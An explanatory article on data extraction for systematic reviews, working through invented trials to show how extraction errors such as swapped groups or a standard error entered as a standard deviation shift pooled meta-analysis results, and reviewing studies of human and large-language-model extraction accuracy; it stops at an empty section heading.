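# Can large language models be trusted to extract data for systematic reviews?

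## What is data extraction, and how does a review turn it into a conclusion?

A systematic review is a study that finds, appraises and combines all the research on a question by a method fixed in advance. Clinical guidelines rely on such reviews because single studies are often too small to settle a question and sometimes contradict one another. After finding the studies and before combining them, reviewers extract data, which means copying or deriving facts and numbers from the study reports into a standard table. Each item in the table is called a data element. Reviewers have mostly extracted data by hand, which is slow, expensive and easy to get wrong. Researchers are now testing whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can take over some or all of the work.

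An invented example makes the stages easier to follow. A team wants to know whether exercise classes prevent falls in people over 70.

### From the question to the form

Much of the guidance on reviews comes from Cochrane, an international organisation that produces reviews of health care and publishes a handbook on conducting them. Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), a set of training slides, lists ten steps, which the exercise team would follow in order. Before looking for studies, the team settles its question, decides which studies will be eligible and fixes its methods. It then searches for studies, discards the ineligible ones and extracts data from the rest. Next, it assesses the risk of bias in each study, analyses the results and draws its conclusions. Some years later, it updates the review.

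Suppose three randomised trials qualify. In the smallest, Trial A, researchers assigned 30 people to a weekly class and 30 to usual care, and followed them for six months. The journal article gives the percentage of each group who fell at least once and the average score on a balance test.

The team needs a form with the same questions for every trial. In *Collecting data*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook, Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) advise reviewers to sketch the tables they expect to publish and derive the questions from them. They prefer questions with a fixed list of answers, including "not reported", and want several people to try the form on a few papers first. They also warn that one trial may appear in several articles, abstracts and registry entries, which the team has to link to avoid counting the same participants twice.

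The form records three kinds of data. Study characteristics describe who took part, where, what treatment they received and who funded the study. Outcome numbers are the results, such as how many people fell. Judgements are the reviewers' own assessments, especially of risk of bias, the chance that how researchers ran the trial pushed its result in one direction. Reviewers of randomised trials assess five possible sources of bias: randomisation, departures from the planned treatment, missing outcome data, outcome measurement and selective reporting of results. They rate each as low risk, some concerns or high risk.

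| Data element | In the article on Trial A | On the form | How it got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Community halls in two towns | Community halls in two towns | Copied |
| Average age | 76 years | 76 years | Copied |
| People in the exercise group who fell | 20% of 30 | 6 | Derived |
| Mean balance score, exercise group | 32.1 | 32.1 | Copied |
| Standard deviation of that score | 95% confidence interval 30.0 to 34.2, 25 people | 5.09 | Derived |
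| Risk of bias in measuring falls | Participants knew their group and reported their own falls | High | Judged |

Even copying a number can involve choosing which one to copy. Li and colleagues ask for five details to specify an outcome: the general subject (such as balance), the test, whether the figure is a final score or a change since the start, how the researchers summarised it for the group, and when they measured it. Articles often contain several results that match the general subject but only one that matches all five details.

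Cochrane requires double extraction for outcome numbers, meaning that two people extract the same data independently and settle their differences. It only recommends double extraction for study characteristics. Verification takes less work, because one person extracts the data and another checks it against the source. According to Li and colleagues, such precautions are needed because peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely notice an extraction error once it is in the table.

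### Copied numbers and derived numbers

Trial A's article reports that 20% of the exercise group fell, so an extractor has to calculate the number of people. That number is 6 if the percentage covers all 30 people who joined the group, but 5 if it covers only the 25 who took the balance test at the end. The usual-care figures show that it covers everyone who joined. The article reports that 40% of the usual-care group fell, which is exactly 12 of the 30 people who joined, whereas no whole number out of the 22 who took the final balance test rounds to 40%. Not every article will give an extractor enough information to work this out.

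The balance score takes more work and requires three statistical terms. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely individual scores spread around the group's average. The standard error (SE) measures how uncertain that average is. It equals the SD divided by the square root of the number of people, so it shrinks as the group grows. A 95% confidence interval is a range extending about two standard errors either side of an estimate, constructed so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true value.

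Software for combining trials usually wants the SD, and articles often print something else. The balance figures for Trial A come from a worked example by Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*. The exercise group has 25 people, a mean of 32.1 and a confidence interval from 30.0 to 34.2. In a large group the interval would be 3.92 standard errors wide. For 25 people the right figure, from a statistical table called the t distribution, is 4.128. So

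SE = (34.2 − 30.0) / 4.128 = 1.02

SD = 1.02 × √25 = 5.09

An extractor who used 3.92 would get 5.36. One who mistook the standard error for the standard deviation would enter 1.02, about a fifth of the true figure. Higgins and colleagues call this mistake particularly misleading. The articles themselves sometimes confuse the two terms, so an extractor who copies carefully can still enter the wrong figure.

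Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, sort extraction errors into types that fit these examples. A value can be inaccurate. An extractor can leave out a result or choose the wrong one, for instance from the wrong date. An extractor can also misinterpret a number, mistaking a median for a mean or an SE for an SD.

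### Combining the trials

For an outcome that either happens or does not, the results of a trial fit in a 2×2 table. Here is Trial A:

| | Fell | Did not fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Usual care | 12 | 18 | 30 |

The risk of falling was 20% (6/30) with exercise and 40% (12/30) without it. The risk ratio is 20% divided by 40%, or 0.50, where 1 would mean no difference. The form has to make clear which event is counted, because the risk ratio for *not* falling is 80% divided by 60%, or 1.33. The two versions can give different answers when a review combines several trials.

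For a score, the simplest comparison is the mean difference. The usual-care group in Trial A averaged 28.3 on the balance test, so the difference is 3.8 points. If the other trials used different balance tests, their points would not be comparable, so the team would divide each trial's mean difference by the SD of that trial's scores. The result is a standardised mean difference, which is about 0.8 for Trial A. The SD then affects the size of the effect as well as the estimate of its uncertainty.

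Next comes the meta-analysis, the statistical combination of the trials' results into one pooled estimate. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, describe most methods as variations on a weighted average. In the commonest, inverse-variance weighting, each study's weight is one over its variance, the variance being the square of the standard error. If Y is the effect in each study,

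pooled estimate = Σ(Y / SE²) / Σ(1 / SE²)

A precise study, usually a large one, therefore gets more weight. Ratios go into this formula as logarithms, because otherwise a halving of risk (0.5) and a doubling (2) would average to 1.25, when they should cancel out.

| Trial | Fell, exercise | Fell, usual care | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 0.50 (0.22 to 1.16) | 11% |
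| B | 40 of 200 | 56 of 200 | 0.71 (0.50 to 1.02) | 62% |
| C | 18 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 0.75 (0.44 to 1.29) | 27% |
| Pooled | | | 0.70 (0.53 to 0.92) | 100% |

All three intervals include 1, so no single trial rules out the possibility that exercise has no effect. The pooled interval does, because its upper limit is 0.92. This is the main attraction of meta-analysis, but it also means that nobody can check the calculation behind the conclusion by looking at any one trial.

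The calculation above uses a fixed-effect model, which assumes that all three trials estimate the same true effect and that their results differ only by chance. A random-effects model assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial around an average. It estimates how much the effects vary and adds that amount to each trial's variance before weighting, which gives small trials more relative weight and generally widens the confidence interval. When the trials differ no more than chance would predict, as here, the two models give the same pooled estimate.

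### From the pooled estimate to a conclusion

A risk ratio of 0.70 means little to a patient without a starting risk to apply it to. If 300 in every 1,000 people over 70 would fall in six months without exercise classes, about 210 would fall with them (confidence interval roughly 160 to 275).

Cochrane reviews use a system called GRADE to rate how certain the evidence for a result is. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes the system in detail. Certainty can be high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and drops one level, or two in bad cases, for each serious problem of five kinds: risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness (the studies asked a somewhat different question), imprecision, and signs that some results were never published.

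The exercise review's certainty rating would probably drop two levels, to low. One level would be for risk of bias, since participants knew whether they were attending classes and reported their own falls, assuming the other two trials worked as Trial A did. The other would be for the small number of events, since only 156 people fell across all three trials and one rule of thumb sets the minimum at 400 events. The rating determines the wording of the conclusion. In a sample table on probiotics for children taking antibiotics, Schünemann and colleagues write that the treatment "probably decreases" diarrhoea where certainty is moderate and "may decrease" it where certainty is low. So the exercise team concludes that classes may reduce falls. If it had judged the risk of bias to be minor, it could have concluded from the same results that classes probably reduce falls.

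In a real review of compression stockings on long flights, from the same chapter, the certainty differed between outcomes. For blood clots without symptoms, the risk ratio was 0.10, based on 2,637 passengers, and the certainty was high. For swollen legs, the average improvement was large, 4.7 points on a ten-point scale, but the certainty was low because nobody had validated the scale and the people using it knew who had worn stockings. The low rating depends as much on these details of method, which somebody had to find in the articles and write down, as on the swelling scores.

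### Language models and earlier software

A large language model is an AI system that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, which lets it write an answer to an instruction. Earlier extraction software learned each task separately from labelled training data, meaning many papers in which people had already marked the right answers. A language model does not need this labelled data, as Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*. It has already learned to handle ordinary language, so a reviewer can describe the data element in plain words and supply the article.

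When Li and colleagues last updated their chapter, in October 2019, each existing tool covered between one and seven data elements, and most only highlighted sentences that might contain the answer. A language model can try to fill in the whole extraction form. In fully automated extraction, its output enters the analysis without a person checking each item, while in AI-assisted extraction, a person verifies what the model has extracted.

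### Scoring an extraction

To score any method, human or machine, researchers compare its output with a reference standard, the set of answers they treat as correct. Suppose the form for a review has 100 data elements, of which the articles report 80 and leave out 20, and a cautious method fills it in like this:

| | Correct value | Wrong value | "Not reported" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles report it | 60 | 2 | 18 | 80 |
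| Articles do not report it | – | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Accuracy is the share of all data elements that the method handled correctly, including those it rightly marked as not reported. Here it is (60 + 19) / 100, or 79%. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of the data present in the articles that the method extracted correctly, which is 60 / 80, or 75%. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of extracted values that are correct, which is 60 / 63, or 95%. Precision is high even though the method lost a quarter of the available data, because nearly all of that loss came from omissions, which precision does not count.

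Gartlehner and colleagues tested AI-assisted extraction in six ongoing reviews and measured a positive predictive value of 99.2% and a sensitivity of 89.4%. Missed items were the most common error.

The 99.2% overstates the method's accuracy for a second reason. In slides on the same study, *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, Gartlehner (2025) reports that 1.8% of data items were in the wrong place, 0.7% were wrong calculations and 0.8% were fabricated. That makes 3.3% wrong values, too many for 99.2% of the extracted values to be correct in the ordinary sense. The study probably used a counting rule like the one in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), the protocol of a similar study. This protocol counts incorrectly extracted values as omissions, so they lower sensitivity but not positive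 predictive value. Under that rule, the cautious method in the table would score 60 / 61, or 98%.

Concordance is the share of data elements on which two extractions agree in substance, whatever their wording. It is measured without a reference standard, so it cannot reveal an error that both extractions share. Under the 2026 protocol, an adjudicator looks up the right answer only where the two methods disagree, so a mistake common to both would pass as correct.

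None of these measures distinguishes trivial errors from harmful ones. Gartlehner and colleagues define a major error as one that seriously compromises the accuracy of the data and could lead to a wrong conclusion if uncorrected. Swapping the two groups in Trial A, so that 12 people fell with exercise and 6 without, would clearly be a major error, but entering the SD as 5.1 would not. Many errors fall between those two, and Gartlehner and colleagues list the subjective judgement involved as a limitation of their study. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* uses separate categories for missing data and hallucinations (invented values), alongside major and minor errors. Its major-error figure would therefore exclude an overlooked death count, which would be a major error under Gartlehner's definition.

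## How does one wrong number change a pooled result?

A wrong number can change a trial's result and how much weight the trial gets in the average. The change in weight is harder to notice and can distort the average more.

### Errors in a trial's result

The pooled estimate is a weighted average, so an error in one trial's result passes into it in proportion to that trial's share of the total weight. If the error is b and the share is s,

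shift in the pooled estimate = s × b

If the result of a trial with 20% of the weight is wrong by 5 points, the pooled estimate is wrong by 1 point. The same rule holds for risk ratios once they are converted to logarithms.

Swapping the treatment and control groups produces a large b. Suppose 10 of 100 people had a stroke with treatment and 20 of 100 had one without it, a risk ratio of 0.5. Swapping the groups changes the risk ratio to 2.0. On the log scale, the result keeps its size but changes sign, so b is twice the size of the true effect. If all the trials in a review agree, this error makes the pooled effect disappear when the affected trial has half the weight, and reverses it when the trial has more than half.

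Trial A was the smallest trial in the review of exercise classes, with only 11% of the weight. If an extractor swaps the trial's groups, the pooled risk ratio changes from 0.70 (0.53 to 0.92) to 0.81 (0.61 to 1.07). The interval now includes 1, so the pooled result no longer rules out the possibility that the classes have no effect.

Copying a number from the wrong row can be just as bad. *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes a meta-analysis of heart failure as a side effect. One trial had reported 68 cases in the treatment group, but the meta-analysis used 482, the number of people who had stopped treatment because of toxicity. That makes the trial's risk ratio about seven times too high. If the trial had 10% of the weight, the pooled risk ratio would be about 22% too high (7.09^0.1 ≈ 1.22). The real distortion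 would be larger, because a trial with more events also gets more weight.

### Errors in a trial's weight

Five hypothetical trials test a treatment meant to lower a symptom score. Each has 50 people per group and a standard deviation (SD) of 10. In four trials the groups end with the same average score, and in the fifth the treated group averages 5 points lower. The standard error (SE) of each mean difference is √(10²/50 + 10²/50) = 2. Each trial therefore has the same weight, 1/2² = 0.25, so a fixed-effect analysis gives the plain average of the five differences, −1.0 (95% CI −2.75 to 0.75).

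Now suppose the article on the fifth trial gives the standard error of each group's average, 10/√50 = 1.41, and the extractor enters it as the SD.

| | Trials 1 to 4 (each) | Trial 5, correct | Trial 5, SE entered as SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| SD entered | 10 | 10 | 1.41 |
| SE of the difference | 2 | 2 | 0.28 |
| Weight | 0.25 | 0.25 | 12.5 |

The fifth trial now has 93% of the total weight, and the pooled estimate is −4.63 (−5.16 to −4.10). The review reports a large and apparently precise effect when it should have found no clear effect, even though every mean was entered correctly.

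The weight went up 50 times because there are 50 people in each group. The SD and the standard error differ by a factor of √50, and the weight changes by the square of that factor. The same mistake therefore inflates the weight more in larger trials.

There is a general formula for errors of this type. If an error multiplies a trial's weight by k, and the trial's correct share was s, then

shift = (k − 1)s / (1 + (k − 1)s) × (trial's result − correct pooled estimate)

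As k grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the pooled estimate approaches the result of that single trial. The formula also covers two mistakes that look quite different. Counting a trial twice is the same as doubling its weight, and omitting it is the same as setting its weight to zero. Here is what happens when each mistake affects the fifth trial:

| Mistake | k | Pooled estimate (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
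| Trial omitted | 0 | 0.00 (−1.96 to 1.96) |
| None | 1 | −1.00 (−2.75 to 0.75) |
| Trial counted twice | 2 | −1.67 (−3.27 to −0.07) |
| SE entered as SD | 50 | −4.63 (−5.16 to −4.10) |

Counting the trial twice is enough to push the interval below zero. Xu and colleagues found both of the simpler mistakes in one published meta-analysis of cancer drugs' side effects. It counted two articles on the same trial as separate trials of severe rash, and it left out a trial that reported diarrhoea.

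Double counting is less obvious when a trial compares several treatments with a single control group. Kanellopoulou, Dwan and Richardson (2025), in *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews*, give a hypothetical example in which reviewers enter a four-group trial as three comparisons and so count the control group three times. Each number is correct, but the trial gets too much weight. One remedy is to merge the three treatment groups and compare them with the control group once.

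The SD mistake also happens in reverse. An extractor who takes a printed SD for a standard error and converts it to an SD will enter 70.7 instead of 10. The fifth trial's weight then falls to a fiftieth of its correct value, and the pooled estimate becomes −0.02 (−1.98 to 1.93). The trial still appears in the table but has almost no effect on the pooled result.

### What a random-effects model can and cannot absorb

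A random-effects model reduces the effect of the error in the main example. With the wrong SD entered, the pooled estimate is about −1.3 (−4.5 to 1.9) instead of −4.63. The fifth trial appears to be very precise and to disagree with the other four, so the estimated between-trial variance is large, about 10. Adding this to each trial's own variance raises the total from 4 to about 14 for each of the first four trials and from 0.08 to about 10 for the fifth. The fifth trial's share of the weight therefore falls from 93% to 26%.

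Those figures come from the simplest way of estimating the variation, the DerSimonian–Laird method. RevMan, Cochrane's software for reviews, now defaults to restricted maximum likelihood, which gives about −1.5 (−4.0 to 1.1). With the correct SD, a random-effects analysis gives −1.0 (−2.96 to 0.96), so both methods produce an estimate fairly close to the correct one but an interval that is too wide.

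The statistical model cannot detect the mistake, so it treats the disagreement as real variation between trials, called heterogeneity. A common measure of heterogeneity is I², the percentage of the variation in results that is due to something other than chance. In the example, I² is 20% with the correct SD and 83% with the wrong one. Deeks and colleagues put rechecking the data first in their list of responses to heterogeneity, and they mention this mistake as a possible cause.

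But this protection depends on the trials disagreeing. Suppose all five trials had found a difference of −1. The correct pooled estimate would still be −1.0 (−2.75 to 0.75). If the fifth trial's standard error were entered as its SD, the estimate would be −1.0 (−1.53 to −0.47). I² would be zero in both cases, and the random-effects and fixed-effect models would give the same answer. The mistake would turn an inconclusive result into an apparently clear benefit, and the output would show no sign of a problem.

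A random-effects model also doesn't help much when the review uses standardised mean differences, which are calculated by dividing by the SD. The fifth trial's correct standardised difference is −5/10, or −0.5. With the wrong SD, it is −5/1.41, or about −3.5. This error changes the pooled estimate from −0.10 to −0.31 under a fixed-effect model and to about −0.7 under a random-effects model. The random-effects model does worse here because it makes the weights more equal, which increases the below-average weight that the fifth trial has under the fixed-effect model.

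Some published reviews have used a standard error in place of a standard deviation (SD). *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a paper on errors in strength and conditioning research, traces an outlying result to this mistake. A trial had found that people's squats improved from 123 to 148 kg, with an SD of 7.7 kg. The meta-analysis divided the improvement by the standard error, 1.7 kg, and reported a standardised effect of 14.1 when the correct figure was 3.1. *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up* reports that correcting the same mistake in a meta-analysis of football as exercise cut the pooled estimate nearly three-fold. The reanalysis, which also removed duplicate values, still supported the conclusion that football improves fitness, but not the conclusions about football compared with running.

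*Inflated effect estimates for vitamin D supplementation* reports that another meta-analysis calculated effect sizes wrongly and counted one placebo group twice. The corrected pooled effect was much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

### Rare events and false zeros

When an outcome is rare, a small extraction error can greatly change a trial's result. Xu and colleagues give the example of a trial with 50 people per group, in which two people died with treatment and one died without it, a risk ratio of 2.0. If the extractor misses one of the two deaths in the treatment group, the ratio falls to 1.0 and the apparent doubling of risk disappears. If 20 people had died with treatment and 10 without it, missing one death in the treatment group would only lower the ratio from 2.0 to 1.9.

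A trial with three deaths gets little weight next to large trials with many deaths. But when the harm is rare, every trial may have only a few deaths. If five identical trials each recorded two deaths against one, the meta-analysis would include only 15 deaths among 500 people. Missing one death in the group with more deaths would change the pooled risk ratio from 2.0 to about 1.8.

Reviewers also sometimes enter zero for a side effect that the article never mentions. Xu and colleagues found a meta-analysis that entered zero severe infections for both groups of one trial, although the trial had reported nothing that fitted the definition. They expect such zeros to pull the pooled estimate towards no effect if the groups are similar in size.

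How much false zeros change the pooled result depends on the effect measure. For risk ratios and odds ratios, Deeks and colleagues explain, the standard practice is to exclude trials with no events in either group, because they give no information about the ratio. A trial with false zeros in both groups therefore doesn't affect the pooled ratio. But it can be included in a pooled risk difference, because zero minus zero is a valid result. Suppose one trial finds 10 events per 100 people with treatment and 20 without, and a second trial of the same size has false zeros in both groups. Combining them halves the risk difference, from 10 percentage points to 5.

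A false zero in only one group can greatly distort a trial's risk ratio. Suppose the true counts are 5 of 100 and 10 of 100, and the extractor enters the 5 as 0. Most software adds 0.5 to each cell of the 2×2 table to avoid dividing by zero, so the risk ratio falls from 0.5 to about 0.05. The trial also loses most of its weight, which limits the error in the pooled result of a large review but may not in a small one.

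### Independent errors and shared errors

Real reviews often contain several mistakes, and their combined effect on the pooled result depends on whether they are related.

Suppose an extractor makes an error in every trial, typically of about 1 point, and the errors are unrelated and equally likely to be too high or too low. Some of them cancel, so with n equally weighted trials the typical error in the pooled estimate is 1/√n points. If every trial instead has the same 1-point error in the same direction, nothing cancels and the pooled estimate is wrong by 1 point however many trials there are. In between, if the errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error in the pooled estimate is √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) points.

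| Number of trials | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.1 | Same error in every trial | Confidence interval, either side of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.39 |

The last column assumes that each trial has a standard error of 2, as in the main example. With five trials, a shared error of 1 point is smaller than the uncertainty the review already reports. With 100 trials, it is more than twice that uncertainty, so the interval will probably miss the true value. Adding trials narrows the interval around the wrong estimate. Even a correlation of 0.1 leaves an error of at least about 0.3 points, however many trials are added.

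To cancel out, errors must go in both directions as well as be independent. Ten extractors who separately enter a standard error as an SD will all inflate the standardised effect. Maassen, van Assen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reproducibility of individual effect sizes in meta-analyses in psychology* that systematic errors bias the average, whereas random errors mainly make the trials look more varied than they are. When they recalculated results from 33 meta-analyses done by people, they got a larger effect than the published one 162 times and a smaller one 165 times. None of the pooled estimates gained or lost statistical significance. This pattern is what we would expect from mostly random errors, but Maassen and colleagues chose the closest match whenever it was unclear which result the reviewers had used, so they may have understated the differences.

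People can also repeat an error across trials. An extractor who misunderstands standard errors may make the same mistake on every trial, and a team may agree to treat every unreported side effect as zero. But different teams misunderstand different things, whereas a language model with fixed instructions may make the same mistake on every trial in a review, and in every other review that uses the same model and instructions.

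If a model assumed that the first column of a results table is always the treatment group, and all three articles in the exercise review put usual care first, it would swap the groups in every trial. The pooled risk ratio would then be 1.44 (1.09 to 1.90), suggesting that exercise classes cause falls. The trials would agree with one another exactly as well as before, so a test for heterogeneity would not detect the error. The test would also miss the error if the model used the standard error as the SD in every trial. Five trials with 50 people per group and a standardised difference of −0.2 would all come out at −1.4.

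In *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, Tan and D'Souza (2026) found that the recurring failures of language models include reversed roles and numbers attached to the wrong analysis. They also report that combining the extracted data amplifies even minor errors. A single wrong result cannot literally be amplified, because it shifts the pooled estimate by only a fraction of the error. But an error in a weight can be, and an error shared across studies grows relative to the confidence interval as a review gets larger.

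A study outside meta-analysis shows how one mistake can be repeated throughout a dataset. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), researchers had language models write code to prepare data from a study that follows the same people for many years. The worst model's code contained a recoding bug. In the analysis of income at age 32, the coefficient for having been in paid work at 19 came out as £10.60 instead of −£38.64. The code had run without warnings and the data looked plausible, and only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct dataset exposed the errors. The best model's data reproduced all six correct coefficients, so the fault lay with the worst model rather than the approach.

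Agreement between two teams reviewing the same question is normally reassuring, because they are unlikely to have made the same mistakes. It is less reassuring if both teams used the same model, since they may share its errors. However, a repeated mistake is easier to fix than many unrelated ones once somebody notices it, because the team can correct the instruction and run the extraction again.

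### Simulations and reruns

In 2022 Xu and colleagues called for simulation studies of how different extraction errors affect pooled results. Ello, Lübbeke and Combescure have since simulated one kind of shared error in *Extracting standard error from the 95% confidence interval of a survival* (2026). Survival here means the proportion of patients who are still alive, or whose disease has not progressed, at a given time. Researchers can calculate its confidence interval on several scales, such as plain or logarithmic, and do not always report which they used. A reviewer who needs the standard error has to calculate it from the interval and may assume the wrong scale.

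Ello and colleagues generated 5,000 meta-analyses of ten studies each for every combination of settings. They made the same assumption about all ten studies and compared the results under wrong and right assumptions. The errors were largest with small studies of 30 people, where the pooled survival was wrong by up to 4% of its value and its standard error by up to 20%. Both errors shrank with larger studies.

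The pooled survival is fairly unaffected because it depends on the studies' relative weights, which don't change if every standard error is too large by the same proportion. The uncertainty of the pooled estimate is still overstated, because it depends on the size of the standard errors themselves. A random-effects model again reduces the error, because the incorrect standard errors account for a smaller fraction of each study's variance.

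They also tried the wrong assumptions on five real studies of patients with brain tumours. The correct pooled figure for survival without progression at ten months was 29.9%, and the wrong assumptions gave figures from 28.7% to 30.8%. They removed nearly all of the error by trying each scale and choosing the one on which the interval was most symmetrical around the estimate.

These results are reassuring about mild errors in standard errors, but we can infer little from them about severe ones, such as the seven-fold error in the main example, or about swapped groups. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* tested the effect of omitting studies by withholding some of the trials from real Cochrane meta-analyses (in one version, all but the largest) and repeating each analysis by its original method. Researchers could simulate severe errors and swapped groups in a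 similar way, by adding them to the same kind of data.

A more direct approach is to repeat a published meta-analysis using data extracted by language models. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) did this for research on intercropping, which means growing two crops together. The original analysis tested whether intercropping uses land more efficiently when the two crops' growing periods overlap less. In the 90 articles that Lu and colleagues used, the human-extracted data gave a slope of 0.290 (0.166 to 0.413), so efficiency rises as the overlap falls.

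They tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. With a single direct prompt, the data from all six gave positive slopes, five of them statistically significant, but the slopes were generally too large. The closest, 0.295, had a confidence interval that included zero. The model that produced it had returned a usable table for only 48 of the 90 articles, which may be why the estimate was so uncertain.

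The direction of the result stayed the same despite many extraction errors, but its size and certainty often changed. The tendency to overestimate is consistent with errors in the same direction, but the study did not separate the effect of wrong values from that of missing articles. The task was also unusually hard, because one article may report dozens of related yields across several sites and seasons. The outcome was a slope across many studies, so the sizes of these errors do not apply to a pooled treatment effect.

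### Which results are fragile?

A result is fragile if a small error could change what the review concludes. The simplest warning sign is a confidence interval that ends close to no effect. In the exercise review, the upper limit was 0.92. Adding seven falls to the exercise group in any one of the three trials would raise it to just above 1, and the review could no longer rule out no effect. Seven is less than 5% of the 156 falls the review counted. A result with a larger effect and a limit far from 1 could withstand many such errors.

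One miscounted event changes a pooled result more when events are rare, because it is a larger fraction of the total. Having more participants does little to reduce this effect if the number of events stays the same. A meta-analysis of 20,000 people with 15 deaths is about as sensitive to a miscounted death as one of 500 people with 15 deaths.

A pooled result is also more fragile when there are few trials, because each trial has a large share of the weight. Deeks and colleagues warn that having few trials also makes it hard to estimate how much the true effects vary, so a random-effects model is least dependable in the reviews that most need it. Adding trials protects well against an error in one trial's result but much less against an error in its weight. Suppose the main example had 49 trials with no difference and one with a difference of −5. Entering the standard error as the SD in that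 one trial would still give it half the total weight, and the pooled difference in a fixed-effect analysis would change from −0.1 to −2.5.

Finally, a review of many trials can still depend on one of them. Trial B has 62% of the weight in the exercise review. Swapping its groups changes the pooled risk ratio to 1.06 (0.80 to 1.40), which no longer shows a benefit, whereas the same mistake in Trial A left an estimate of 0.81. Kanellopoulou and colleagues advise peer reviewers to compare the most heavily weighted study with its original report, and to look for SDs that are far larger or smaller than the rest. This is a good use of limited time, because an error in the most heavily weighted study's result does the most harm, and because a wrong SD may be the only reason the study has so much weight. It works less well when a model has made the same mistake in every trial, since no single trial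 then stands out.

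## How often do human reviewers make extraction errors, and how often do these change the conclusion?

Researchers who check published reviews against the original articles typically find extraction errors in more than half of the reviews or meta-analyses they check. Correcting these errors changes the direction or statistical significance of a result much less often. In some studies it never did, and in one it did so in a quarter of the meta-analyses.

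### Early checks of published reviews

In 2005, Jones and colleagues had a statistician recheck the data in reviews from a single Cochrane group. According to Xu and colleagues, 20 of the 34 reviews (59%) contained errors. Mathes and colleagues report that about 23% of the errors were misinterpretations, such as confusing a standard error with a standard deviation. Every error changed a summary result, but Jones and colleagues judged that none affected a review's conclusions. Only one person rechecked the data, so some of the statistician's own mistakes may have gone unnoticed. In 2017, Mathes and colleagues could find only six studies of how accurately people extract data.

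Gøtzsche and colleagues (2007) checked a harder task, the calculation of standardised mean differences. They picked two trials at random from each of 27 meta-analyses and had two people extract the data independently. They counted a difference of more than 0.1 as an error. This limit is strict but reasonable, since many common treatments improve on a placebo by only 0.1 to 0.5. In 17 of the 27 meta-analyses (63%), the result for at least one of the two trials was wrong. They recalculated the pooled result for ten of the meta-analyses with errors, and seven (70%) were off by more than 0.1. Because those ten were all known to contain an error, 70% is a poor estimate of the rate among meta-analyses in general.

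### Errors and defensible choices

Two careful people can extract different numbers from the same article without either being wrong. Carroll, Scope and Kaltenthaler (2013), in *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, tried to separate these legitimate differences from errors. They compared three reviews of whether surgeons should replace the whole joint or only half of it after a hip fracture. One review was their own, which they used as the reference standard. For most comparisons, the reviews shared six trials. Each trial had four numbers (the events and the people in each group), which made 24 numbers per outcome.

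Depending on the outcome and the review, 8% to 17% of the numbers were errors. For example, one review put three deaths in one group and four in the other, although the trial had not reported which groups the seven deaths were in. A further 8% to 42% of the numbers differed because the reviewers had made different choices. One article listed both completed and planned repeat operations, and for one group, two reviews counted all six while the third counted only the three completed. Mathes and colleagues give the error rate in this study as 8% to 42%, which counts these choices as errors.

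The choices and errors together had little effect on the pooled risk ratio for death within a year, which was 0.85, 0.87 or 0.80 depending on whose data were used. They had more effect on the risk ratio for repeat operations, which at the longest follow-up was 0.33 (0.17 to 0.64) with Carroll and colleagues' data and 0.47 (0.22 to 1.01) with another review's. Carroll and colleagues report that none of the differences between the reviews was significant. That is true of these two estimates, whose intervals overlap widely, but only the first interval excludes 1, so a reader of the second review could conclude that the evidence was unclear.

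Tendal, Higgins and colleagues, in *Disagreements in meta-analyses using outcomes measured on continuous or rating scales* (2009), had five experienced methodologists and five PhD students extract data from the same 45 trials, which came from ten Cochrane reviews. The extractors worked in separate rooms for a week and had the review protocols but not the finished reviews. Tendal and colleagues then compared every pair of extractors, counting two results as agreeing if their estimates and confidence intervals differed by less than 0.1.

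Pairs of reviewers agreed on 53% of the trials but on only 31% of the pooled results. The median disagreement on pooled results was 0.22, and in 10% of cases it was at least 1. For comparison, inhaled steroids, which doctors consider clearly effective for asthma symptoms, have an effect of 0.49. The methodologists agreed with one another on more trials than the students did (61% against 46%), but on only slightly more pooled results (33% against 27%).

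Plain errors caused only a small part of this disagreement. Among the 41 trials on which people disagreed, someone had misread or mistyped a number in four, got the direction of the effect wrong in four, and used a standard error as an SD in two. People chose different groups to compare in 15 trials and different dates in nine. One trial had reported no SDs. All five students left it out, while the five methodologists each worked out a different SD. The methodologists' results for the trial ranged from −1.82 to 0.34, though one of them had also chosen a different date.

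The protocols left many such choices open. None of the ten specified which measurement scale to prefer, and only three specified which time point. One called for "long term" results, meaning after more than 26 weeks, but its two trials reported five such time points between them.

Of the 100 pooled results, 14 led to a different conclusion from the published review. Seven lost statistical significance, three gained it, and four, all from the same two-trial meta-analysis, favoured the control group where the review had favoured the treatment. Real teams would do better, because the ten people worked alone on unfamiliar topics and never met to settle their differences. But Tendal and colleagues expect that, with protocols this vague, two pairs of extractors would still often disagree.

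### The largest check

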